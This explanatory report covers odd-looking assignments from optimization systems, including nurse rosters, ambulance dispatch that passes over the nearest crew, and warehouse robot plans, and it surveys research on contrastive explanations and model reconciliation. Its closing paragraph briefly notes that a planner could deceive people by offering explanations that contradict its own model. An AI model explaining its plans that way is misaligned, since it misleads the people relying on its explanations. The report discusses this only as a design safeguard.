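# Explaining assignments that serve the group but look wrong to the individual

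## How can a correct plan look wrong to the person it directs?

Mathematical optimization uses mathematics to pick the best option from a very large number of alternatives. Hospitals use it to build nurse rosters, transport companies to plan routes and crews, and schools to draw up timetables. Someone specifies a quantity to minimize or maximize and the rules a plan must obey, and a program called a solver searches for the plan that scores best. When that quantity is a total over many people, such as their combined waiting time or inconvenience, the best plan for the group may include an instruction that looks like a mistake to one member. A nurse may get the one shift they dread, or an ambulance dispatcher may see the software pick a crew that is not the nearest. An instruction that looks wrong to the person who receives it, whether or not it is wrong, is an odd assignment. The recipient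 usually cannot tell whether it is wrong, and even an honest explanation may not settle the question.

This report uses several terms from operations research, the discipline that applies these methods to management. The *objective* is the quantity to minimize or maximize, and a collective objective covers a whole group. *Constraints* are rules that a plan must not break, such as that every shift needs a nurse and nobody works two shifts at once. An *optimal solution* is a plan that satisfies all the constraints and does at least as well on the objective as any other plan that satisfies them. In *Contrastive Explanations of Centralized Multi-agent Optimization Solutions*, Zehtabi, Pozanco and colleagues (2023) define such a problem by its list of people, its possible plans, its constraints, its objective and whether that objective is minimized or maximized. They add that most real cases are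 over-constrained, meaning that people's wishes conflict so much that no plan can grant them all. In these cases, even a correct plan will disappoint someone.

### Three nurses and three shifts

Nurses A, B and C must cover the day, evening and night shifts for a month, with one nurse on each shift. Each nurse has a burden score for each shift, and higher scores are worse. The scores for day, evening and night are 1, 3 and 5 for A, 2, 7 and 12 for B, and 4, 3 and 11 for C. The goal is to minimize the sum of the three assigned scores. There are only six possible rosters, so anyone can check the best one by hand.

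| Nurse A | Nurse B | Nurse C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| night (5) | day (2) | evening (3) | 10 |
| day (1) | night (12) | evening (3) | 16 |
| evening (3) | day (2) | night (11) | 16 |
| night (5) | evening (7) | day (4) | 16 |
| day (1) | evening (7) | night (11) | 19 |
| evening (3) | night (12) | day (4) | 19 |

The cheapest roster is strikingly lopsided. B and C each get the shift they mind least, and A gets the shift A minds most.

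A will want to know why they were given nights rather than days. Days are the *foil*, the alternative A expected and is comparing the plan with. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, answer such questions by adding the foil to the problem as a constraint, solving it again and comparing the two plans. If A must work days, the lowest total is 16, with B on nights and C still on evenings. A gains 4 and B loses 10, so the group is worse off by 6. If the figures are right, and if the ward has properly adopted both the rules and the aim of minimizing the sum, A's month of nights is a legitimate trade-off.

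Those are big assumptions, and even adding up the costs treats one unit of burden for A as equal to one unit for B, which is somebody's decision rather than a fact about nurses. Real wards do use such numbers, though. *A Component Based Heuristic Search method with Adaptive Perturbations* (2008) describes a large UK hospital where every pairing of a nurse with a weekly shift pattern has a preference cost, based on the nurse's wishes, the pattern's general appeal, and the nurse's recent shifts.

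### What nurse A can see

A's penalty is 1 for days and 5 for nights, so a move to days looks like a reduction of 4. A has never seen B's figures and doesn't know that B would lose 10. With three nurses, A could ask the others. But the wards in the UK hospital had up to 30 nurses, and a typical contract allowed 50 to 100 weekly patterns. Even at 50 patterns each, the schedules of 30 nurses can combine in about 10⁵¹ ways, including those that leave a shift short.

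Kraus, Azaria and colleagues (2019) argue in *AI for Explaining Decisions in Multi-Agent Environments* that group decisions are harder to explain than the decisions most research on explainable AI deals with, because the person affected may not know the goal. Everyone agrees that a program that classifies pictures should be accurate, but the goal of a program that allots shifts depends on other people's preferences. In their example, two teachers share a classroom and each has to teach for four hours. Alice would like to work from ten to two but is given eight to noon. If each teaches in one unbroken block, no other timetable is possible, because Alice is free only from eight to two and Bob only from nine to four. Alice knows only her own availability. Bob has to stay an hour later than he would like, and Kraus and colleagues leave open whether the school should tell him that Alice's other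 commitments are the reason. They suspect that the answer depends on whether the two are friends or have never met.

Privacy can also make a plan look wrong. *Agree to Disagree* (Raymond, Malencia et al., 2021) uses the term subjective unfairness for cases where limited knowledge makes a person's idea of the correct outcome differ from the actual one. In its example, two passengers both want a priority seat. Both are truthful and accept the same ranking of claims, but neither wants to describe an illness to a stranger. Whoever concedes first to protect their privacy still believes they had the better claim, and they may be right, because a fair decision needed the fact they withheld. Similarly, when a nurse on the ward would rather not discuss their health or family, the solver has to plan without that information.

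*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) describes a mismatch between the planner's model of a task and the person's. A plan can be optimal in the planner's model but wasteful in the person's. This happens when the person does not know the planner's goal, is mistaken about the current situation, or has a different idea of what the available actions require and bring about. In the paper's example, a robot tucks in its arm before it drives anywhere, which looks like a wasted step to an onlooker who does not know that the robot can topple over with its arm out. An explanation, on this account, is a small correction to the person's model that makes the plan optimal there too.

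Correcting the person's model to match the planner's is surely right in the robot's case, but in nurse A's case it assumes that the planner is right, which has yet to be shown. Chakraborti and colleagues allow that a person might negotiate a change to the planner's model instead, but their method computes only corrections that bring the person's model closer to the planner's. If the planner's model of nurse B is wrong, such a correction passes the error on to A.

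### An old record and an unchanged explanation

Suppose B's night cost of 12 dates from last year, when B had a small child at home and no help. B's circumstances have since changed, and the night cost is now 4. The roster with A on days, B on nights and C on evenings then has a total cost of 1 + 4 + 3 = 8. This is lower than the current roster's 10, so the ward has the wrong roster and A's complaint was justified.

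But nobody has updated the record. When A asks about days, the solver runs again on the stored figure of 12 and returns 16. A reads that the change would leave A better off by 4 and B worse off by 10, which is exactly what A would have read if the record had been right. The arithmetic is correct and the comparison is faithful to the model, but nothing in the text indicates that one of the inputs is a year out of date.

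A smaller error than recording 12 instead of 4 for B's nights could also make the roster wrong. The alternative costs 4 plus the cost of B's nights, so the roster is wrong if the true figure for those nights is below 6. A figure of 7 would leave it right, although the explanation would still overstate B's loss by a factor of two. Errors in the data can also be deliberate. If A had claimed a cost of 12 for nights instead of 5, the present roster would have totalled 17 on paper, and A would have avoided nights altogether by shifting them to someone else.

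### The same roster every month

Now suppose all the figures are correct and the ward runs the program every month. Each time, it puts A on nights, for a total cost of 10. After three months A has borne 15, C 9 and B 6, though no single month's roster contains a mistake. The roster even passes a test that gives more weight to the worst-off nurse, because A's cost is 5, while each of the other five possible rosters gives some nurse a cost of at least 7.

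Suppose instead that the ward had asked to keep the heaviest accumulated burden as low as possible, and to use the monthly total only to break ties. The roster would be the same for the first three months. In the fourth, another month of nights would bring A's burden to 20, whereas giving A days and B nights would leave the three of them at 16, 18 and 12. A's fourth month of nights is therefore correct under the original objective but wrong under this one, and nobody can tell from that month's figures which objective the ward wants.

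Torres, Zehtabi and colleagues (2024) give an example with two lecturers in *Temporal Fairness in Decision Making Problems*. Over four semesters the first has taught 8.5 courses and the second 3.5, and the department has three more to assign. The researchers score fairness by dividing the gap between the heaviest and lightest loads by the total number of courses and subtracting the result from 1. For the new semester alone, an even split scores 1 and giving all three courses to the second lecturer scores 0. Over all five semesters, the even split scores 0.67 and giving all three to the second lecturer scores 0.87. A program that maximizes the score over all semesters gives the second lecturer all three courses, then two and a half of the next three, after which both have taught nine. Even splits would leave the gap at five courses.

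Their general method is to maximize Q + βF, where Q is the quality of the plan, F is its fairness in light of past plans, and β is a weight. Another factor can make old burdens count for less than recent ones. Someone has to choose both numbers, since the mathematics does not determine them. Taking past plans into account also produces odd assignments, such as suddenly giving the second lecturer every course, and that lecturer will think the program has broken.

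Rotation is a simpler fix. *The Fair Periodic Assignment Problem* (2025) treats a repeating roster as fair when all workers cycle through the same tasks, and studies how many extra workers this can require. For the three nurses, a full rotation over three months means one month on each shift. Their total burden rises from 30 to 48, and although everyone works the same shifts, A bears 9, B 21 and C 18. A solver can optimize for equal shifts or equal burdens, and the nurses should decide which the ward aims for.

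### Five ways to get an odd assignment

A's month of nights might therefore be a legitimate trade-off, or it might result from wrong data, a wrong objective, a missing constraint or fact, or a solver that stopped before reaching the optimum. These five explanations look the same to A, but each calls for a different test and a different remedy.

Faulty plans may be common. For *It Was a Magical Box*, Lawless, Schoeffer and Udell (2025) interviewed 15 people who had built optimization models for real projects. One, an operations research analyst in transportation, said that data is never completely accurate and that the practical question is how good it has to be. The analyst also said that "99% of the time, something was not included in the model." Customers look at a proposed plan, object that they can't do that, and are told that they never mentioned it. The 99% is a figure of speech, and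 the sample is small, with six of the 15 recruited through personal connections. Still, several interviewees described showing people a draft plan to find out what the model lacks. If that is how missing rules are found, a complaint about an odd assignment is evidence about the model, and a ward that treats it only as a failure to understand will lose that evidence.

In the example, suppose that A has a medical exemption from night work that nobody entered. The plan reached its low total of 10 only by breaking that exemption. Without the two rosters that put A on nights, the best total is 16.

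An omission from the model can also go unnoticed until circumstances change. Suppose C is not qualified to work nights alone and the model leaves this out. The optimal roster has C on evenings, so the total of 10 is correct and no one notices the omission until A falls ill before a night shift. *OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined optimization models written by AI for such hidden faults. Thirteen language models each turned 484 problem descriptions into a mathematical model and computer code, and experts checked the results. For some language models, as many as 31.1% of the answers with the right optimal value still contained a structural error, such as "at most two" where the description required exactly two. Faulty constraints outnumbered faulty objectives by 571 to 92. Faulty objectives probably make up a larger share in real workplaces, since exercises like these usually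 state the objective outright.

A wrong objective and a missing constraint are both forms of *misspecification*, a gap between what the designers wrote into the program and what the group wants. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) gives a stricter definition for objectives alone. An objective is misspecified when its author, given their beliefs about the task, would expect it to produce what they want, but at least one plan that is optimal in the real setting violates at least one of their expectations. The paper's simplest example is a supervisor who confuses two switches and so writes a goal that leads the machine to the unsafe one.

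That definition assumes a single author with a single set of expectations, and a ward has neither. Nurse A expected days and got nights, which is disappointing but doesn't by itself mean the objective is misspecified. It is misspecified if it permits someone to work nights for a whole year when the nurses as a group expect that nobody will. In practice, it is seldom clear whose expectations count. *Fairness and Decision-making in Collaborative Shift Scheduling Systems* (2020) points out that planners can formalize legal and economic criteria to a great extent, but perceived fairness stays vague, and planners and health workers may have different ideas of it.

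The solver can also fail to find the best plan. Lawless and colleagues interviewed one developer whose first model ran for over 24 hours. The developer then broke the problem into stages and used heuristics, rules of thumb that find a decent plan quickly. Others agreed a time limit with the client, such as fifteen minutes for a monthly planning run, and accepted a plan that was good enough. A crude heuristic for the ward would let the nurses choose in alphabetical order. A takes days, B takes evenings and C has to take nights, for a total of 19, almost twice the optimum.

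Zehtabi and colleagues assume that the solver has found an optimal plan. When it has not, answering the recipient's question may reveal the failure. If C asks for evenings, even rerunning the same crude rule with that request fixed puts A on days and B on nights, for a total of 16. This alternative was supposed to justify the original plan, but its lower total proves that the original plan was not optimal.

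## Why might the nearest ambulance not be sent, and do dispatchers accept it?

The ward could name the person who would lose out if nurse A got days, but an ambulance dispatcher often can't name who would lose out if the nearest crew were sent. If the dispatcher follows software instructions to leave that crew where it is and send one from further away, the person who benefits has not called yet and may never call.

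Many services never face the problem because they follow the *closest-idle* rule, which requires sending the free ambulance that can reach the patient soonest. *Modeling IN out-of-hospital emergency medical services*, a 2026 review, describes the rule as intuitive and widespread among both ambulance services and researchers. Any departure from it looks odd to the dispatcher who has to give the order, to the nearer crew that stays behind, and to the patient, if they are told.

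### Two calls and two ambulances

Jagtenberg (2016), in *Efficiency and Fairness in Ambulance Planning*, describes a region with two towns and two ambulances. A call comes in every 45 minutes on average, nine in ten of them from Town 2, and an ambulance that takes more than 12 minutes counts as late. The driving times here are invented, but they produce the same conflict as Jagtenberg's example. Ambulance 1 is 5 minutes from Town 2 and 10 from Town 1. Ambulance 2 is 10 minutes from Town 2 and 18 from Town 1. Someone in Town 2 calls while both ambulances are free, and a second person calls before the ambulance sent to the first has finished.

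| Sent to the first call | First patient waits | Second patient waits, if in Town 1 | Second patient waits, if in Town 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance 1 (nearest) | 5 minutes | 18 minutes (late) | 10 minutes |
| Ambulance 2 | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |

If the second caller lives in Town 1, the closest-idle rule leaves them with an ambulance 18 minutes away. If ambulance 2 had gone to the first call, both patients would have waited 10 minutes and neither ambulance would have been late.

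The dispatcher, though, must choose without knowing whether a second call will come. Jagtenberg estimates that a call ties up a Dutch ambulance for about 38 minutes. If calls arrive at random, one every 45 minutes on average, there is a 57% chance of another within that time, and about a 6% chance that the next one comes within that time and from Town 1. Sending ambulance 2 removes this 6% risk of a late arrival, but the first patient waits 5 minutes longer, while the next patient gains only about 3 minutes on average, counting cases with no next patient as zero. So ambulance 2 should go if the service wants as few late arrivals as possible, and ambulance 1 if it wants the shortest average wait.

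Jagtenberg computed the best policy for each aim and found the same split. For the same call from Town 2, with the same map and ambulances, the policy that minimizes late arrivals sends ambulance 2, and the policy that minimizes the average response time sends ambulance 1. A dispatcher who asks why ambulance 2 is going can't judge the answer without knowing which aim the service has adopted. If a comparison includes only the risk of lateness, ambulance 2 will always look like the right choice.

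Such an order is also hard to defend afterwards. In 43 cases out of 100, no second call comes while the first ambulance is out, so the only visible result is a patient who waited 10 minutes when a free ambulance was 5 minutes away.

### From two units to a whole region

In a 1972 study of response areas for two emergency units, Carter, Chaiken and Ignall showed that sending the closest unit is not always best for the system. Usanov, van de Ven and van der Mei (2019) raise the same concern about fire trucks, since always sending the closest may leave gaps in coverage for future incidents. Most researchers still kept building the closest-idle rule into their models with little discussion, and many believed that no other rule could do much better.

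Jagtenberg, Bhulai and van der Mei (2016), in *Dynamic ambulance dispatching*, tested that belief. Their rule first picks out the free ambulances that can reach the patient within the time limit, then sends the one whose absence would least reduce coverage in the rest of the region. They assume that every ambulance is busy for a fraction *q* of the time. If *k* free ambulances are within reach of a neighbourhood, at least one of them will be available for the next call there with probability 1 − *q*ᵏ, so the *k*th ambulance adds (1 − *q*)*q*ᵏ⁻¹ to that probability. If *q* is 0.3, the first ambulance adds 0.7, the second 0.21 and the third 0.063. The rule weights these figures by each neighbourhood's share of the calls and adds them up over all the neighbourhoods an ambulance can reach. It therefore tends to send one of three ambulances that stand close together rather than the only one near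 a busy district.

The simulation covered the Dutch region of Utrecht, which has about 1.2 million inhabitants, with 19 ambulances and a call every ten minutes. The share of late arrivals fell from 5.3% to 4.3%, a relative reduction of about 18%, but the average response time rose from 390 to 535 seconds, or 37%. Per thousand calls, that means ten fewer late arrivals and about 40 more hours of waiting in total. For each late arrival avoided, the other patients together wait around four hours longer.

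Dutch services are supposed to reach 95% of the most urgent calls within 15 minutes, and they usually set aside three of those minutes for answering the call. In the simulated region, ambulances reached 94.7% of these calls on time under the closest-idle rule, which misses the standard, and 95.7% under the new rule, which meets it. A manager concerned only with the standard would have a reason to switch, even though the average patient would wait almost two and a half minutes longer.

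The average rises because the objective only measures whether an ambulance arrives within 12 minutes. An arrival after 11 minutes scores as well as one after 4. When no free ambulance can arrive in time, the rule selects one to protect coverage for later calls, regardless of its distance from the patient. Jagtenberg gives an example from a version of Utrecht with eight ambulances, using a policy that a computer worked out for the same objective. Part of the region is within 12 minutes of only one base. If that base's ambulance is out, the next closest is the last one covering the whole east side, so the policy tends to send an ambulance from the west instead. Either ambulance would count as late, so the longer wait doesn't affect the score.

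I doubt that many people would defend this to the patient.

The objective counts a 13-minute response and a 40-minute response as the same failure. If the difference matters to the service, the objective is misspecified, and an accurate comparison of the two plans would not reveal the error, as with the outdated record on the ward.

Jagtenberg and colleagues conclude only that the closest-idle rule can no longer be called near-optimal if the sole aim is to reduce late arrivals. They do not claim that their own rule is preferable in practice. They expect decision makers to stay with closest-idle because of the long waits under the new rule, and they advise services to consider whether a time limit is how they want to measure performance. A later chapter of Jagtenberg's thesis compares dispatch rules with an imaginary planner who knows every future call. For a large Dutch provider, closest-idle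 produced about 2.7 times as many late arrivals as that planner, and a better rule about 1.9 times as many. Much of the remaining lateness may come from not knowing who will call next.

### Letting the less urgent patient wait

Jagtenberg and colleagues treated all patients as equally urgent, but other models send a farther ambulance only to less urgent patients. *Dynamic penalty-based dispatching decision-making for improved emergency response in urban environments* (2025) simulates Manhattan with 100 ambulances and a call every minute. An urgent call always gets the nearest free ambulance. For a less urgent call, the program adds a penalty to the travel time of each free ambulance within eight minutes. The penalty is high if many calls are likely near that ambulance and few others could answer them. The program then sends the ambulance with the lowest total.

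Under this rule, the average response time for urgent calls stayed below six minutes in 90% of the simulated periods, compared with 75% under closest-idle. The simulation covered only 25 five-hour periods for each rule, so the gap is about four periods. Less urgent patients had fewer very short waits and fewer very long ones. The researchers call the work a proof of concept and do not recommend an immediate switch.

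Always sending urgent patients the nearest suitable ambulance may lose little of the benefit that comes from sometimes sending a farther one. In a 2019 simulation, *Two-Tiered Ambulance Dispatch and Redeployment considering Patient Severity Classification Errors*, the optimizer could pass over the nearest suitable ambulance for any patient. It did so for only 5% to 9% of patients labeled high-risk, depending on how many ambulances had advanced crews. Distance mattered less for patients labeled low-risk.

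Guigues, Kleywegt and Nascimento (2026), in *Policies for the Operation of an Ambulance Fleet under Uncertainty*, put the conflict into a single sum. Each time a call arrives, a solver looks for the set of orders that minimizes

cost to current patients + cost of keeping callers in a queue + Γ × expected future cost.

The last term is their *preparedness metric*. For each station, they calculate how often, in the long run, no suitable ambulance would be available there for a call, given the station's current ambulances. Sending a busy station's only ambulance raises this figure a lot, while sending one of four from a quiet station hardly changes it. Γ sets how much future patients count relative to the present one. Someone has to choose it, as with the weight on fairness in the lecturers' timetable. In their tests, a minute of waiting also counts four times as much for an urgent call as for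 any other call.

The same sum can also justify passing over the nearest crew if it lacks the right skills. If a basic ambulance is 10 minutes away and an advanced one is 20 minutes away, either can be the better choice, depending on the emergency.

Guigues and colleagues used call records from Rio de Janeiro to compare their method with nine others, including closest-idle. Their method had the lowest total cost in most cases and was among the best on response time. It did worse when ambulances were scarce, because it treats each station as independent, and in a stretched service ambulances keep crossing into each other's areas. They also cite another researcher's earlier finding that one of the first preparedness rules could perform worse than closest-idle. Dispatchers may therefore be right to distrust such a rule when ambulances are scarce.

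Guigues and colleagues cite good evidence that delay lowers the chance of surviving a cardiac arrest, but studies of other emergencies often found no significant link between response time and survival. For most kinds of emergency, nobody can accurately predict how a delay will affect the patient. Guigues and colleagues therefore offer their numbers as examples, not guidelines for dispatch. This uncertainty weakens both the case for always sending the nearest ambulance to a less urgent patient and any explanation that treats minutes saved as harm avoided.

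### When the nearest crew stays behind by mistake

Sometimes the nearest ambulance is not sent simply because dispatchers don't know which one it is. Dean (2008), in *Why the Closest Ambulance Cannot be Dispatched*, studied a fire department's ambulance service in an American city. The dispatch system could not identify the closest ambulance once vehicles had left their stations or usual areas, so dispatchers had to guess, and nobody could track how often they guessed right. Dean concluded that the most important improvement would be a policy of sending the closest ambulance. A patient in that city would not be able to tell a wrong guess from a well-calculated trade-off like those in Utrecht.

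Optimizers can also work from the wrong ambulance positions. Jagtenberg tested two versions of the coverage rule, one that uses each ambulance's real position and one that treats a returning ambulance as if it had already reached its base. The second is easier to run when satellite positions are missing, but it can be wrong about which ambulances will arrive in time, and it performed worse in the eight-ambulance simulation. A dispatcher who could see the position the program was using for each ambulance could quickly catch such an error.

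Rules that protect urgent patients also depend on recognizing which patients are urgent. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, examined 1,110 confirmed cardiac arrests in Copenhagen and found that dispatchers had recognized 77.5% of them during the call. A missed arrest may still get an urgent response for another reason. But if it is labeled low priority, a rule like the one for Manhattan may send a more distant ambulance to a patient who urgently needs the nearest one.

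### What dispatchers want to know

The dispatch rules from Utrecht, Manhattan and Rio have been tested only on simulated calls. Neither that work nor the research on dispatchers described below tested how dispatchers, crews or patients respond to an explanation for not sending the nearest ambulance, and all the evidence on acceptance is indirect.

*Towards Designing an Assistant for Semi-Automatic EMS Dispatching* (Reuter-Oppermann, Morana and Hottum, 2017) proposes software that would pick up keywords from the call, choose a suitable algorithm, suggest an ambulance, and explain both choices. For a life-threatening emergency it would always suggest the closest free ambulance. For other emergencies the service could aim for a short average response time, little lateness, or a weighted mix of the two. These aims can require different ambulances for the same call, so dispatchers need the explanation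 to name the aim.

The evaluation of this design was still being planned. Reuter-Oppermann and colleagues hoped that explanations would improve decisions and also increase trust and acceptance, but much of the research they built on concerned online shopping and advice services. Misplaced trust can do more harm in dispatch than in shopping, because a dispatcher who accepts an order based on a wrong vehicle position may leave a patient waiting. From their dealings with call centre managers, the researchers expected some to trust only algorithms that are fairly easy to understand and others to be content with knowing the general idea and the objective.

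Blomberg and colleagues tested software on working dispatchers in a randomized trial, though it concerned alerts, not assignments. A machine-learning model analyzed emergency calls in Copenhagen and flagged suspected cardiac arrests. Dispatchers saw an on-screen warning for a random half of the flagged calls and no warning for the rest. According to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence*, the tool did not explain how it reached its predictions.

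Over all the calls it processed, the model on its own caught 85.0% of cardiac arrests, while dispatchers caught 77.5%. But its warnings made no clear difference to dispatchers' performance. Among the 654 confirmed arrests in the main analysis, dispatchers recognized 93.1% with a warning and 90.5% without one, a difference that could be due to chance (P = 0.15). They took about 1.7 minutes to do so in both groups.

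Dispatchers had reason to be cautious about the warnings. The registry could not confirm a cardiac arrest in 2,122 (82%) of the 2,581 calls assigned to the warning group. The trial could also have missed a small benefit, because Blomberg and colleagues had based its size on a difference of ten percentage points, and dispatchers without warnings already recognized more than 90% of the arrests in the analysis. The trial does show that a model can outperform dispatchers on paper without changing much of what they do. Nobody received an explanation, so the trial didn't test whether one would have helped.

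*Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch* (Wilson, Roach and colleagues, 2026) offers the closest look at what dispatchers want from an explanation. The researchers spent more than 50 hours in a Welsh control centre that sends specialist teams, by helicopter or car, to the most serious cases, and recorded a further 22 hours of work in detail. Two people, one of them a clinician, watch a list of nearly 2,000 emergency calls a day and send a team to about 15 incidents. They first decide which calls to open, then which to listen in on or ask questions about, and finally whether to send a team.

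Staff were reluctant to let an algorithm suggest the final step. They felt that human oversight would be meaningful only if a person had reviewed the information from the call. At a minimum, they wanted the system to give its reasoning and the source evidence, such as what a witness had said and whether that witness was a bystander or a paramedic. They also wanted to see the intermediate steps they would have gone through themselves. One pointed out that when you ask a colleague about a judgement, the answer is very short and easy to probe. They imagined that an algorithm's answers would be long and awkward to question at a desk where two people exchange information or speak to someone outside about every two minutes.

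These are opinions about a tool that did not exist, and experience with a real one might change them. The decision also differs from the one in Utrecht, because staff in Wales mainly decide whether a patient needs a specialist team at all. But the staff's objections were specific. Official records of a crew's skills and equipment often differ from what the crew really has. Staff keep track, in their heads or on paper, of which team has had an equipment fault since the morning, which hospital is short of space and when a team will be free again. If they hear a baby crying in the background of a call about a choking child, they ask whether that baby is the patient. If a dispatcher rejects a suggestion because of such a fact, the model's data may be at fault.

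The staff do not seem to object to the trade-off itself. Wilson and colleagues report that when ordinary ambulances are scarce, a specialist team can get stuck with a patient who no longer needs it, and staff then think harder about keeping these teams free for patients who will need them. Staff already weigh the current patient against one who has not yet called, and they can ask the colleague at the next desk to explain a decision.

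## What do people ask about a plan, and how does a planner answer?

The Welsh dispatchers liked a colleague's answers because they were short and easy to probe. To answer as well, software has to handle the questions people really ask. Much of the evidence on those questions comes from automated planning, the branch of AI in which a program called a planner works out a series of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. The planner needs a model of the task, which describes the starting situation, the goal, and the available actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before anyone can carry it out, and effects, which are the changes it makes. Actions may also have costs, such as the time they take.

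Krarup and colleagues use the example of a warehouse with two robots, Tom and Jerry, and six shelves in a ring. Pallet 1 has to go to shelf 6, and pallet 2 has to go from shelf 6 to shelf 1. A robot must set up a shelf before either robot can unload there, and it can't set up a shelf while carrying a pallet. Only one robot fits at a shelf. In the best plan, Tom sets up shelves 6 and 1 and then drives on to shelf 2, which looks like a mistake because there is nothing to do there. Jerry delivers both pallets and finishes after 20 minutes.

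### "Why A rather than B?"

Krarup and colleagues first studied what people ask by showing 15 participants, none of whom worked in planning, animations of three plans: a family crossing a river, trucks and aeroplanes delivering packages, and a robot arranging objects on a grid. The participants wrote 168 questions, of which 151 (89.9%) were both contrastive and local. A contrastive question has the form "why A rather than B?", though people often leave the foil B unsaid. A local question is about a particular decision in the plan, whereas a global one is about the model or the planner in general.

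The researchers sorted the 151 questions into seven types. The table gives an example question about the warehouse for each type, and the last column gives the length of the plan the planner found when it had to respect the foil.

| Type of question | Times asked | Warehouse example | Plan with the foil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why do A at all? | 75 | Why does Tom drive to shelf 2? | 23.5 minutes |
| Why do A at this point rather than B? | 35 | Why does Tom set up shelf 6 rather than load pallet 2? | None exists |
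| Why not do A? | 17 | Why doesn't Tom load pallet 2? | 23.5 minutes |
| Why do A before B rather than after? | 10 | Why does Jerry unload pallet 1 before pallet 2? | 27.5 minutes |
| Why do A outside a certain period? | 6 | Why does Jerry unload pallet 2 outside minutes 11 to 13? | 23.5 minutes |
| Why not do A much earlier or later? | 6 | Why doesn't Tom set up shelf 1 at least 8 minutes later? | 27.5 minutes |
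| Why not do A within a certain period? | 2 | Why doesn't Jerry unload pallet 2 between minutes 11 and 13? | None exists |

The two questions about minutes 11 to 13 get different answers because the first lets the planner drop Jerry's action and have Tom deliver the pallet.

For two of the three animations, the researchers told participants to ask only about decisions in the plan, which must have raised the share of local questions. Participants didn't get that instruction for the first animation, but 65 of their 67 questions about it still began with "why". A more serious limit is that the researchers had explained each task in detail beforehand. They mention a drilling project in which users at first asked mostly global questions, to check that the model was right, and asked about particular actions once they trusted it. Nurse A, who has never seen the ward's objective or B's figures, is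 in the same position as those users were at first. A system that answers only "why A rather than B?" may not answer the questions Nurse A needs to ask first.

### Turning a question into a constraint

Suppose someone asks why Tom drives to shelf 2. The foil is any plan without that trip. Krarup and colleagues' software finds such a plan in four steps.

1. The person selects the action and the type of question from a menu.
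2. The software adds the foil to a copy of the model as a constraint. It creates a marker that is true at the start, makes the trip erase it, and requires the marker to be true at the end. Any plan that includes the trip now fails. To force an action into the plan, the software instead creates a marker that only this action can set, and adds the marker to the goal.
3. The same planner solves the altered problem, and a separate program checks the new plan against the original model.
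4. The two plans appear side by side with their costs, and colours mark the actions that the planner has added, removed or rescheduled.

The new plan omits the seemingly mistaken trip to shelf 2 and takes 23.5 minutes, 3.5 minutes longer than the original. Without that trip, Tom is in Jerry's way at shelf 1, so Tom has to turn back and deliver pallet 2 while Jerry waits with pallet 1.

The person can now accept either plan or ask another question, which adds another constraint. Krarup and colleagues call this exchange *plan negotiation*.

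The answer can depend heavily on how the person phrases the question. Someone who thinks Tom should deliver pallet 2 might ask why Tom sets up shelf 6 at minute 3 rather than loading the pallet. The software then keeps everything before minute 3 fixed, so both robots end up holding pallets with no shelf ready, and neither can finish. If the person instead asks why Tom never loads pallet 2, the planner finds a 23.5-minute plan in which Tom sets up both shelves first. Someone who saw only the first answer would wrongly conclude that Tom can't deliver the pallet.

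The planner can also satisfy a request in a useless way. When the researchers asked why Tom doesn't set up shelf 4, the planner had Tom set up the shelf but never used it. They then required the requested action to contribute to the goal. This time Tom carried pallet 1 to shelf 4, put it down, picked it up again and took it to shelf 6, and the plan grew to 29 minutes. Neither plan shows whether shelf 4 could be of any real use.

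The comparison can also make the foil look worse than it is, because the planner doesn't always find the best alternative. In the plan where Tom sets up shelf 1 at least 8 minutes later, he waits until minute 17, although the question allowed minute 16. Starting at minute 16 would have cut the 27.5 minutes to 26.5.

Krarup and colleagues tested the method on 840 randomly generated questions about 12 standard planning problems. Answering usually took at most a few seconds longer than finding the original plan. For 86 questions, the planner found no plan within the time limit, which was three minutes for most problems. A person who reads "no plan found" should know that this doesn't prove that no plan exists. Some of the added constraints led to better plans than the original, and one shortened a plan by a third. In these cases, as with nurse C's request for evenings, asking the question showed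 that the original plan was not optimal.

In their second user study, 20 volunteers imagined working in the warehouse and questioned the 20-minute plan until they were satisfied. Ten saw the differences between the plans in colour, with the costs highlighted. The other ten saw the same kind of alternative plans without these aids. Median satisfaction with the explanations, on a five-point scale, was 4 in the first group and 3 in the second. The difference was statistically significant, although the reported figures suggest that the test treated each rating as if it came from a different person. Since both groups could ask questions and see new plans, the study measured only the value of highlighting the differences. It didn't measure the value of solving the problem again or test whether anyone understood the plan correctly.

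Several participants wanted more than a comparison. One expected a good explanation to include "the rules for the plan", and another wanted a sentence instead of two lists of actions. The lists show that Tom's trip saves time, but the reader has to work out that Tom would otherwise block Jerry.

The main weakness of this negotiation for someone with an odd assignment is that they can only add constraints, so every plan the planner offers still obeys the original model. Nurse A could ask for days, or for no more than two weeks of nights, but could not remove a rule or tell the system that B's night cost has fallen from 12 to 4. If A believes the model is wrong, A's only option is to reject every plan.

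### Correcting the listener's model

Model reconciliation, the approach Chakraborti and colleagues introduced with the robot that tucks in its arm, corrects the listener's model instead. Their program needs a description of that model as well as the planner's own. To find the smallest sufficient set of corrections, it tries single corrections first, then pairs, and so on. In a block-stacking task with ten differences between the two models, two or three corrections were enough. The search can be slow, though: for one such problem, it took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten.

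The shortest explanation can also stop working when the person learns something new. To explain why a robot tucks in its arm, it is enough to tell an onlooker that the robot can't drive with its arm out. But the robot also has to crouch before driving, and tucking in its arm makes it crouch. An onlooker who later learns only that it has to crouch will expect a separate action for that, and the plan will look wrong again. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a longer kind of explanation, with enough corrections that nothing the person later learns about the planner's model can undermine it.

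*Expectation-Aware Planning* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2019) gives a search and rescue example. A robot inside a damaged building takes a route that looks wrong to the commander outside, whose map is out of date. The robot can tell the commander that one passage is blocked and another is clear. It can also clear away rubble to take a route that makes sense on both maps, though it isn't the best route on either. A ward could likewise give nurse A the days A expected, but this would leave the group worse off by 6. B would then get nights and find the roster odd.

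Chakraborti and colleagues point out that a planner could deceive people if it could offer corrections that contradict its own model. Their rule against such corrections prevents deliberate deception, but it also prevents the planner from treating the person's model as the right one.

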